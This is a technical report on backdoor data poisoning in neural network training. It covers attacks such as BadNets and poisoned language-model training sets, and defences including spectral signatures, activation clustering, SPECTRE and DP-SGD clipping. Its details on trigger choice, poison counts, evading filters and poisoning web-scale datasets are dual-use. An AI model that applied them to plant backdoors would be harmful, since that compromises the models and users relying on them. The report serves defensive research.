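# Backdoor data poisoning in neural network training, and defences that act on batches

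## Mini-batch training, backdoors and what a batch-level defence is

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker. The network behaves as its owner expects on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can implant a backdoor without modifying the network directly, by adding a small number of altered examples to the training data. This is called data poisoning, and researchers first demonstrated such backdoors in deep networks in 2017. Networks learn from a small group of examples at a time, known as a mini-batch. The altered examples affect the network through these mini-batches, and some defences try to stop them at that point.

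### How a network learns from mini-batches

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph and returns a score for each possible class. The loss measures how poorly the output for a training example matches the example's label. It is near zero when the network confidently predicts that label and large when it confidently predicts another. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training set.

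The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would be slow. Practitioners therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD): they shuffle the training set, cut it into mini-batches of B examples and take one step per mini-batch. A full pass through the data is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs with a new shuffle each time. The step is

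θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/B) · Σ gᵢ(t)

Here θ(t) stands for the weights after t steps, and the sum runs over the B examples in the current mini-batch. The per-example gradient gᵢ(t) is the gradient of the loss on example i alone, and the learning rate η scales the step.

This rule does not depend on where an example came from. If a mini-batch of 128 holds one poisoned example, the training code adds its gradient to the 127 clean ones in the same way as any other. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) makes the same split for the whole training set, with one sum of losses over benign examples and another over poisoned examples. An honest trainer minimises the total.

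A mini-batch gradient is also a noisy estimate of the full gradient. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out that the two are equal on average if the sampling is fair, but the gradient of any single batch can be far from that average. An unusual batch gradient is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. They add that it is hard to work back from the sum to the individual examples, so a defender who wants to treat examples differently has to do so before averaging their gradients.

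### The trigger, the target class and the measures of success

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a backdoor with dogs, parrots and a yellow sticker. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes, including dogs and parrots. An attacker has added a small yellow sticker to 250 photographs of dogs and other animals that are not parrots, and changed their labels to "parrot". The sticker is the trigger, "parrot" is the target class, and the 250 photographs are the poisoned examples. After training, the network still recognises a plain dog as a dog, but it classifies a dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot.

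According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the network picks up the sticker because the content of these images contradicts their label, and only the trigger connects the images to that label. The trigger is also easy to learn, so relying on it is an easy way to reduce the loss.

This is a dirty-label attack, because anyone who looks at the photographs can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples are real parrots labelled "parrot", so a check of the labels finds no error. The drawback for the attacker is that the network can fit the label by recognising the parrot and may ignore the sticker. Goldblum and colleagues describe clean-label methods that address this by making the natural content of the image harder to learn from. Human inspection offers little protection against clean-label attacks. Han, Atefi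 and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples in which an attacker had perturbed the features but left the labels intact.

Researchers judge an attack by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test images without the trigger, and a successful attack leaves it almost unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, because a network can classify those correctly without a backdoor.

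Evaluating a defence also requires measuring how much clean data it discards. Han and colleagues note that a defender could defeat almost any attack by discarding most of the training set. In their tests against clean-label backdoors, the only method with a significantly lower ASR than theirs discarded so much data that the resulting model's accuracy fell below 50%.

Two numbers also describe the size of an attack, the poison rate (0.5% in the example) and the poison count (250). Guo and colleagues also define a poison rate within each class, which can be much higher. In the example, 250 of the 5,250 images labelled "parrot" carry the sticker, or 4.8%. A defender who examines the data class by class would therefore find poison in the "parrot" class at nearly ten times the overall rate.

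When datasets differ in size, an attack with a lower poison rate can still use more poisoned samples. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, held the rate at 1% while varying the size of the training set and found no consistent trend in attack success. It concluded that a fixed percentage does not make attacks on different datasets comparable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested models that summarise program code. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a training set of 10,000 samples contains one poisoned sample, and the ASR of two of their models was zero. At the same rate, 200,000 samples contain twenty, and the backdoor worked with every type of trigger they tried. For large language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number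 of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes.

### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker can influence only the data. Goldblum and colleagues contrast this with conventional computer security, which tries to keep outsiders away from a system, whereas people who build datasets gather material from anonymous sources on the web. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what each side controls when a developer adopts somebody else's dataset. The attacker can manipulate the training set but cannot change the model, the training schedule or the way the finished model processes its inputs. The defender can change all of these and clean the dataset.

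Guo and colleagues call this partial control. They assume that the attacker may know the network's architecture, loss function and training settings, which matters for adaptive attacks, those designed to evade a particular defence. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker replaces a small subset of the examples, and that the defender doesn't know how many were replaced, which ones, or what method the attacker used.

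Han and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of captioned images, by buying expired internet domains that the collection pointed to. That rate is one fiftieth of the rate in the sticker example, but it still amounts to roughly 40,000 images.

This threat model excludes an attacker who trains the network for the victim, edits its weights, or, as Shumailov and colleagues assume, controls the order of the batches. Because the defender shuffles the data, the attacker can choose what the poisoned examples look like but not which mini-batches they land in.

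### How many poisoned examples a mini-batch holds

With mini-batches of B = 128, the 50,000 photographs make 391 batches per epoch, the last one smaller than the rest. At a poison rate of 0.5%, a full mini-batch contains 128 × 0.005 = 0.64 poisoned examples on average. Each image in the batch has a 99.5% chance of being clean, so the chance that the whole batch is clean is about 0.995^128, or 53%. About 47% of batches therefore contain at least one poisoned example.

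In a typical epoch, about 206 batches are entirely clean, 132 hold one photograph with a sticker, 42 hold two, and only ten or so hold three or more. A defender who looks at one batch in isolation therefore has at most one poisoned example to find in about 86% of cases. In those batches, there is no cluster of poisoned examples for methods that search for groups of similar suspicious examples to detect.

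A simple defence could remove the strangest image from every batch. Even with a perfect measure of strangeness, more than half of the 391 removals would be of clean images, because more than half of the batches contain no poisoned ones. Losing about 200 clean images out of 50,000 would do little harm, but no perfect measure exists. A batch of 128 has only about thirteen images labelled "parrot", and among them a blurred parrot may well look stranger than a sharp photograph of a dog with a sticker.

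These settings are common in the field. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, used poison rates from 0.5% to 2% and mini-batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Such an attack can also succeed. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports an ASR of 96.7% with 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and no defence, and 91.8% with only 50. That attack selected which images to poison, so poisoning randomly chosen images might work less well. With 50 poisoned images and batches of 128, about seven in eight batches contain no poison.

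Some experiments make the task much easier for a defender who works batch by batch. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on CIFAR-10 that placed ten poisoned examples in every batch of 128, close to 8% of the batch, and reached an ASR above 98%. A detector that compares examples within a batch has far more information to work with there than in the sticker example, so a good result at that density would be weak evidence that the detector works on sparse poison. Souly and colleagues, who deliberately varied the density, do not expect realistic attacks to put many poisoned samples in one batch.

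Batch size changes how poisoned examples are spread across updates, but not the poison rate. At a rate of 0.5%, a batch with B = 1,024 holds about five poisoned examples, and almost every batch contains at least one. With B = 1, each poisoned example produces its own update, undiluted by clean gradients. Wang and colleagues tested this effect on their code models at a poison rate of 0.1%, and the mean ASR fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. Part of that fall may have occurred because larger batches left the whole model undertrained. Over a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer updates, and the quality of the summaries on clean code also dropped, in one of the three models almost to nothing.

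### Where a defence can act

Before training starts, a defender can examine a source lot, the examples that one contributor or website delivered together. Poison may be far more concentrated there than at any later stage. Wang and colleagues found that half of the repositories in a widely used collection of Java code contributed at least twenty functions each, so a single compromised repository could easily bring in twenty poisoned samples. Once shuffling has scattered these samples, a defender needs a record of their origin to group them by source again. Stokes and England (2021) propose cryptographic records for this purpose in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, and Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails that let a defender exclude a malicious contributor after an attack. Such records can show who supplied an image and whether anyone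 has altered it since, but not whether the supplier was honest.

A defender can also filter the whole training set, which allows all 250 stickers to be compared at once. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, states the reasoning behind this approach: poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, and that difference should make them detectable. This is the separability assumption, and many later attacks are designed to break it.

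During training, the defender can intervene in a single mini-batch after computing the per-example gradients and before updating the weights. The sparse counts above make it hard to detect poisoned examples at this point, but a defence can instead limit how far any one example moves the weights, which doesn't require knowing whether the example is poisoned.

The remaining option is to accumulate statistics over many batches, for example by recording the loss on each image every time it appears. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that poisoned examples often reach a low loss early in training, which such a record can reveal. However, the network may learn the backdoor while the defence is still collecting evidence. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a poison rate of 5% produced an ASR above 99% within the first epoch, whereas at 0.05% two of the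 three models showed almost no backdoor for three epochs. The table applies all four options to the sticker example, also assuming that one contributor sent all the poisoned images in a lot of 1,000.

| Where the defence acts | What the defender can compare | Poisoned examples within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Source lot | One contributor's images | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Whole training set | All images at once | 250 of 50,000 (0.5%) |
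| One mini-batch | 128 images and their gradients | 0.64 of 128 on average, and none in 53% of batches |
| Statistics over many batches | A history for each image | 250 of 50,000, with a new reading each epoch |

Defences also differ in what they assume is trustworthy. Han and colleagues separate methods that assume all the labels are trustworthy, methods that assume nothing is trustworthy and look for statistical outliers, and methods that rely on a base set, a small collection of examples that the defender believes to be clean. Each type can fit more than one row of the table.

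The literature has no settled name for defences that work through mini-batches. Guo and colleagues sort defences into data level, model level and training-dataset level, where "data level" refers to the inputs that a finished model receives. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses "data-level" for filtering training data as well. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes every defence applied before or during optimisation as training-time defence, so a filter that runs once over the dataset and a change to the update rule fall in the same category. "Batch-level" is even more ambiguous, since a "batch" of data can also mean a delivery from a supplier. In this report, a batch-level defence acts on mini-batches during training, or on statistics gathered batch by batch. This definition covers the last two rows of the table. Filters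 for source lots and whole datasets are still relevant because they are alternatives to batch-level defences and because several batch-level methods developed from them.

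## 2017 to 2019: the first backdoors from a few dozen images and the first filters

Two papers demonstrated backdoors in deep networks in 2017, and filters for whole training sets followed in 2018. The two papers assumed very different attackers. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a customer pays the attacker to train a network. The attacker controls the whole training process, but has to use the customer's choice of architecture and pass an accuracy test on images the attacker never sees. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker is an insider who can slip a few images into a company's data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set.

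### The two founding attacks

Although the attacker in *BadNets* could have set the weights by hand, Gu and colleagues implanted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set. They began with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. The paper presents success with "only 10%" of the training images poisoned as notable, though that is a large share by later standards. In some runs, they also had to change the learning rate or the mini-batch size to make training converge, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do.

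Gu and colleagues' second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs and a trigger the size of a Post-it note. Whether the trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, the network classified more than 90% of the stop signs carrying it as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a normal network. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

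Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Their best-known trigger is a pair of purple sunglasses, meant to make the network recognise any wearer as one chosen person. With 57 poisoned images, the ASR was about 90%. It exceeded 90% in a variant where the sunglasses were barely visible in the training images and fully visible at test time. The paper's headline claim that around 50 poisoned samples are enough for an ASR above 90% comes from these results. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% without poison. A narrower backdoor, which responds only to slightly noisy copies of one photograph, needed five poisoned images and worked in all ten repetitions.

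The figure of 50 depends heavily on the trigger. When Chen, Liu and colleagues used faint black-framed glasses instead, 57 images gave an ASR of only 7.25%, and they needed about ten times as many to match the sunglasses. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. They also photographed five friends wearing real glasses. With real sunglasses as the trigger and 40 poisoned images, two of the friends fooled the network in every photograph, but the other three did not, even with 200 poisoned images.

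The 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would make up roughly 11% of an average target class, because the dataset averages only about 470 images per person.

### Why the network learns the trigger so readily

In the sticker example, the network can reduce its loss on the 250 poisoned photographs by memorising them one by one or by learning that a yellow sticker means "parrot". The sticker rule fits all 250, and it conflicts with nothing in the clean data because no clean photograph has a sticker. A rule such as "brown fur means parrot" might also fit many of the poisoned dogs, but it would raise the loss on thousands of clean dogs, so training would undo it. Gu and colleagues set up the same situation on MNIST, where they checked that the corner where they put the trigger was dark in every clean image.

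Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the networks. On MNIST, some of the filters in the first layer, which detect small visual patterns, responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons remained when they retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker.

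*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that a classifier amplifies any signal that strongly predicts a label. The representations of poisoned images should then share a large component that clean images of the same class lack, and a defender can look for that component.

### Why the simplest checks failed

Before anyone had tried this idea, Chen, Liu and colleagues tested two simpler checks against their own attacks. One was to count the images per label, since the attacker adds images to a single class. This failed because the clean dataset already had many more images of some people than of others, so a few dozen extra images did not stand out.

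The other check was outlier detection. They averaged all the training images, measured how far each image was from that average in pixel values, and removed the farthest 5%. In tests against two of their strongest attacks, this removed none of the poisoned images, probably because pose, lighting and background change far more pixels than a faint pair of sunglasses does. Tran and colleagues applied their own, more refined filter directly to raw pixels and also found the signal too weak to detect.

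Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried training only the last layer on poisoned data, starting from a network whose first 37 layers had learned from clean faces. This raised the number of poisoned images needed for the faint sunglasses trigger to more than 577, but 11 were enough for a random-noise trigger to reach an ASR of 99.86%.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for the shared component in the representations. Their method first trains a network on the untrusted data, then processes each class separately:

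1. Compute the representation R(xᵢ) of each of the n examples with that label, using one of the network's late layers.
2. Subtract the class average R̂ from every representation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the poison count.

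After doing this for all classes, the defender trains a new network from scratch on what remains. The score in step 4 is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

Suppose a class has ten images, each represented by two numbers. Eight clean images lie on a square around the origin, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two poisoned images both lie at (4, 3), so the class average is (0.8, 0.6). The clean images vary equally in all directions, so the poisoned pair determines the direction in which the class varies most, v = (0.8, 0.6). After centring, each poisoned image is at (3.2, 2.4), its projection onto v is 3.2 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.6 = 4, and its score is 4² = 16. The highest clean score is 5.76, at (−1, −1). A defender who correctly estimates that two images are poisoned removes three images, the poisoned pair and the clean image at (−1, −1).

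Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the clean and poisoned averages, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The covariance matrix of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ(clean) + εΣ(poisoned) + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the extra variation caused by the gap between the groups. In the example, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 to the variance along v, where the natural spread contributes 0.6. The lemma states that if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, some cut-off along v separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The example just meets this condition, since ‖Δ‖² is 25 and the threshold is 6 × 0.75/0.2 = 22.5.

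Because ε is in the denominator, rarer poison has to lie farther from the clean data to meet the condition. The averages must be about 11σ apart at 4.8% poison, as in the sticker example, and about 24σ apart at 1%. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection may succeed at smaller distances.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with small coloured shapes as triggers and 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In their main results, the ASR before filtering ranged from 74.2% to 99.9%. After one round of filtering and retraining, it was within about one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake, and clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the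 retrained network's ASR was only 2%. Leftover poison can still be harmful, because the same number of images was enough to create a backdoor in the face recognition experiments.

Tran and colleagues tested whether a varied class might hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned images of cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

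### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, similarly observe that a network classifies a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" for different reasons. They expect this difference to be visible in the network's activations, so they train a network on the untrusted data, record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example and group them by label. They then compress each group to ten dimensions and split it in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two cluster centres.

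Since k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three tests. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes, because a clean class tends to split roughly in half while a class with 15% poison splits 85 to 15. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most reliable test in their experiments was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it assigns most of them to another class, they are probably poisoned and probably came from that class.

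On MNIST with 10% poison, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. The smaller cluster of film reviews contained 479 examples, and its most prominent words included the trigger alongside "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in reviews labelled negative.

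The tests that decide which cluster is poisoned were less clear-cut. One clean MNIST class split 70 to 30, and a traffic-sign class with 30% poison split 71 to 29, so the size test cannot distinguish them. That traffic-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. The poisoned shares were all at least about twice the 4.8% in the sticker example. Guo and colleagues add that the representations do not separate well when triggers are subtler, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

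### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures fail when the clean images vary more in another direction than the poison does. In the ten-image example, suppose the clean points spread three times as far at right angles to the line from the origin to the poisoned pair, perhaps because the class contains both green and grey parrots. That direction has the largest variance, so it becomes v. Both poisoned images project to zero on it, so the filter removes only clean parrots.

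*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this happens often in practice. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack began to work at around 64 poisoned images, but the older filter worked reliably only from about 512. Through much of the range between those numbers, the filter removed so many clean images and so few poisoned ones that the retrained network had a higher attack success rate than one with no defence. Tran and colleagues had reported better results at 250 poisoned images, and the choice of trigger and layer may explain part of the difference.

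Hayase and colleagues first whiten the representations, rescaling them so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the stretched example, whitening shrinks the difference between green and grey parrots, and the poisoned pair stands out again. However, the defender does not know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the examples would also cancel the extra variation from the poison. The method therefore uses a robust estimator, an algorithm that recovers the mean and covariance of the clean majority even when some of the data is corrupt.

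The number of examples needed for robust estimation's guarantee grows with d²/ε², where d is the length of the representation and ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. For d = 4,096 and ε = 5%, that is almost seven billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 clean images per class. They first reduce the representations to a small number of dimensions, k, which an algorithm chooses for each dataset. The choice of k matters because the defence could fail completely at k = 60. Even k = 10 would need 40,000 examples by the same rough count, so although the guarantee explains the design, it does not cover these experiments.

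The final step is a new score. Poison may lie along one direction or several, so the score gives each direction a weight that depends on its variance:

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1))

Here h̃ᵢ is the whitened representation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, and I is the identity matrix, which is what Σ̃ would be if there were no poison. With α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h̃ᵢ. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. They tested this score on data where half of the 250 poisoned images carried one pixel and half another. It left 30 poisoned images in the data, compared with 69 for squared length and 97 for the top direction alone.

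*SPECTRE* removed the backdoor at every poison count tried in its own single-pixel experiments. In an independent test, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied SPECTRE to an attack on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. The defence worked on some datasets, but on STL10, an image benchmark, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the testers specified which class was poisoned.

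### What these filters assume, and why a mini-batch is too small

All three filters assume that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon showed that this assumption could fail, with a clean-label attack in which spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes. Later attackers deliberately tried to break the assumption.

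Like the size test in activation clustering, spectral signatures and *SPECTRE* need a rough estimate of the poison count. The filter leaves poison behind if the estimate is too low and discards more clean data than necessary if it is too high. Even a correct estimate can lead to a large loss of clean data when the defender does not know the target class. In the sticker example, with a correct estimate of 250, spectral signatures remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. *SPECTRE* avoids most of this loss by identifying the target class first.

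None of these filters transfers directly to mini-batches. A batch of 128 contains about 13 target-class images, which after centring can vary in at most 12 directions, so their covariance matrix gives no information about the thousands of other directions in a representation of length 4,096. A shorter representation helps, but not enough. The finite-sample version of Tran and colleagues' lemma requires a number of examples that grows with d/ε. For a representation of length d = 64 and ε = 4.8%, that is more than 1,300 examples of the class, or about 100 batches' worth, before any constant or logarithmic factor. The defender could pool 100 batches, but the weights change after every batch, so the representations would come from 100 slightly different networks.

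Most batches also contain too few poisoned examples for the filters to find the component they share. The filters need a network that has already learned the backdoor, because the trained network amplifies the trigger. A defence that acts during training needs a different signal, and from 2020 researchers looked for one in the per-example gradients.

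## 2020 to 2021: what a poisoned example does to a mini-batch update, and what clipping changes

Every mini-batch update is the sum of a clean part and a poisoned part:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (η/B) · [Σ(clean) gᵢ(t) + Σ(poisoned) gⱼ(t)]

In the sticker example, the second sum usually has one term or none. A single term can still matter, because an example's effect depends on the length and direction of its gradient. Along any given direction, an example moves the weights in proportion to ‖g‖ · cos φ, where ‖g‖ is the length of its gradient and φ is the angle between the gradient and that direction. One poisoned example with a gradient of length 5 moves the weights as far as fifty examples with gradients of length 0.1 that point the same way.

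### One long gradient among 127 short ones

In a hypothetical batch of 128 images, one image is poisoned and its gradient has length 5. The other 127 gradients each have length 0.1 and are at right angles to one another. The sum of these clean gradients has length 0.1 × √127 ≈ 1.13, so after dividing by 128 they contribute about 0.009 to the average gradient. The poisoned example contributes 5/128 ≈ 0.039, over four times as much as all the clean examples together.

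Clipping shortens any per-example gradient that exceeds a set limit down to that limit, without changing its direction. With a limit of 0.1, the clean gradients stay as they are, and the poisoned example contributes 0.1/128 ≈ 0.0008, less than a tenth of what the clean examples contribute.

Some real clean gradients point in similar directions, because photographs of parrots have features in common and because many images push the weights in similar ways early in training. If all 127 clean gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, the clean part would have length 0.099, and the unclipped poisoned part would be only two fifths as long. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. An average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between the clean gradients is enough to make the clean part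 as long as the poisoned part.

However, clean gradients at right angles to the poisoned gradient do not cancel its push, even when their sum is longer. Clipping therefore slows the backdoor in this example by a factor of fifty but does not stop it. Clipping is much better at limiting one unusual example than at limiting many whose gradients point the same way, because their small pushes add up. In one epoch of the sticker example, 250 poisoned gradients clipped to 0.1 and pointing the same way would move the weights by 250 × 0.1/128 ≈ 0.20, before scaling by the learning rate. The 49,750 clean gradients would together move them by only about 0.17 if their directions were unrelated.

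Poisoned gradients tend to be large when the label contradicts what the network has learned. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single layer of weights. The gradient of an example is its input multiplied by a number that depends on how wrong the prediction is. This number is small for a parrot that the model recognises confidently and large for a dog labelled "parrot". If an attacker doubles this number, half as many poisoned examples have the same effect. Clipping caps the size of each example's gradient, so increasing it beyond the cap no longer makes up for having fewer poisoned examples. The paper concludes that an attack then needs gradients that are distinguishable from the clean ones as well as large.

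### What the gradients of poisoned clothing images look like

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared poisoned and clean gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing. For each epoch, they recorded the average gradient of the clean examples and that of the poisoned ones, then computed the ratio of their lengths and the cosine similarity between their directions.

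Hong and colleagues distinguish two ways in which poison changes a model. In feature collision, the poisoned examples contradict what the clean data teaches. They produced this by laying an image of a coat over an image of a dress and keeping the label "dress". In feature insertion, which is how backdoors work, the poisoned examples teach the model a feature that the clean data lacks. They produced this by putting a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelling those images "coat".

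The first collision experiment trained logistic regression from scratch on 10,800 dresses and coats plus 100 poisoned images. The second further trained a small neural network that had already learned all ten classes, using data that contained the same 100 poisoned images. In both experiments, the poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine similarity between the two was negative, so they pushed the weights in partly opposite directions. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length was higher in the retrained network because it had already fitted the clean images, so their gradients had become short. The differences in length and direction became clearer and steadier as the coat became more visible in the poisoned images.

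With the backdoor, the poisoned gradients again differed clearly in length from the clean ones in the first epochs of retraining, but the difference then shrank. By the end of the 20 epochs, the cosine similarity was close to zero. Hong and colleagues interpret this as the network learning the new feature with little disturbance to its existing ones. Once the network has learned to classify images with a white square as "coat", the poisoned images have a low loss and short gradients, which other defences use to find them.

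Hong and colleagues varied the white square from a single pixel to 14 × 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. They expected a larger square to require larger changes to the weights. They report that the differences between clean and poisoned gradients generally grow with the strength of the poison, so triggers that are easier to see also tend to be easier for a defender to detect from the gradients.

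The direction of a gradient is a less reliable signal than its length for targeted attacks, which aim to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs. Hong and colleagues reviewed published attacks and estimated how each would affect the gradients. They expected indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy, to cause a large difference in direction. They expected the difference to be large or unstable for targeted attacks on neural networks, because the cosine similarity can move to zero when the attacker uses less poison.

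The experiments make the signal look stronger than it would be for a batch-level defence. The measurements are averages over an epoch, so a defender cannot tell from them whether one poisoned gradient would stand out in one batch. The backdoor measurements also come only from a network that had already learned the clean task, whereas a network trained from scratch starts with long gradients on the clean images too.

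### What makes a trigger fast to learn

Because the poisoned gradients shrink once the network has learned the trigger, a defence that relies on their length has less time to act when the trigger is easy to learn. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied what determines the speed. They trained models on the objective

L(clean) + β · L(poisoned) + λ · Ω(w)

where L is the loss, β is the weight given to the poisoned examples, and Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which restricts how complex a model can become, and λ sets its strength. As β rises from 0 to 1, the model goes from ignoring the poison to treating it like any other data. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. A curve that falls steeply at the start belongs to a model that learns the backdoor from even a slight exposure.

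The initial slope is

∂L(test)/∂β = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(poisoned)

Here L(test) is the loss on triggered test images with the attacker's label, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves around the current weights. The slope is steep when the poisoned gradient is long and points in a direction that also lowers L(test). These are the same two properties as in the worked example. Strong regularisation increases the curvature, which makes H⁻¹ smaller and the slope flatter.

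In the experiments, models learned the backdoor faster when they were more complex, when the attacker poisoned a larger share of the data, and when the trigger was larger or more visible. For simple two-class classifiers, Cinà and colleagues found settings that gave high accuracy on clean data and at which the backdoor hardly worked. A larger or more visible trigger left fewer such settings.

They also fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. With 5% poison and 10 epochs, the backdoor worked on 41.6% of triggered images for ResNet18 and 72.0% for ResNet50. After 50 epochs, the figures were 52.6% and 80.7%. With 15% poison, all four figures were between 88% and 95%. Using the smaller network or training for less time weakened the backdoor but also lowered clean accuracy, which was above 95% throughout. Neither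 change was an adequate defence at these poison rates.

### DP-SGD: clip, sum, add noise, step

Hong and colleagues argue that a general defence should limit the length of poisoned gradients and reduce their difference in direction from clean ones, without trying to identify which gradients are poisoned. They call this gradient shaping. They tested it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a privacy algorithm that Martín Abadi and others published in 2016. Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one training example, so the model reveals little about whether that example was in the data.

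Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, set out the algorithm. For each mini-batch, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient to the length c, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/c).
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate, and divide by B.
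4. Take a step of size η against the result.

The clipping norm c limits the length of each example's gradient, and the noise multiplier σ sets the amount of noise relative to that limit. In the worked example with c = 0.1 and σ = 1, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.1/128 ≈ 0.0008. This equals the poisoned example's clipped contribution, so the noise can easily mask that example's effect on a single update.

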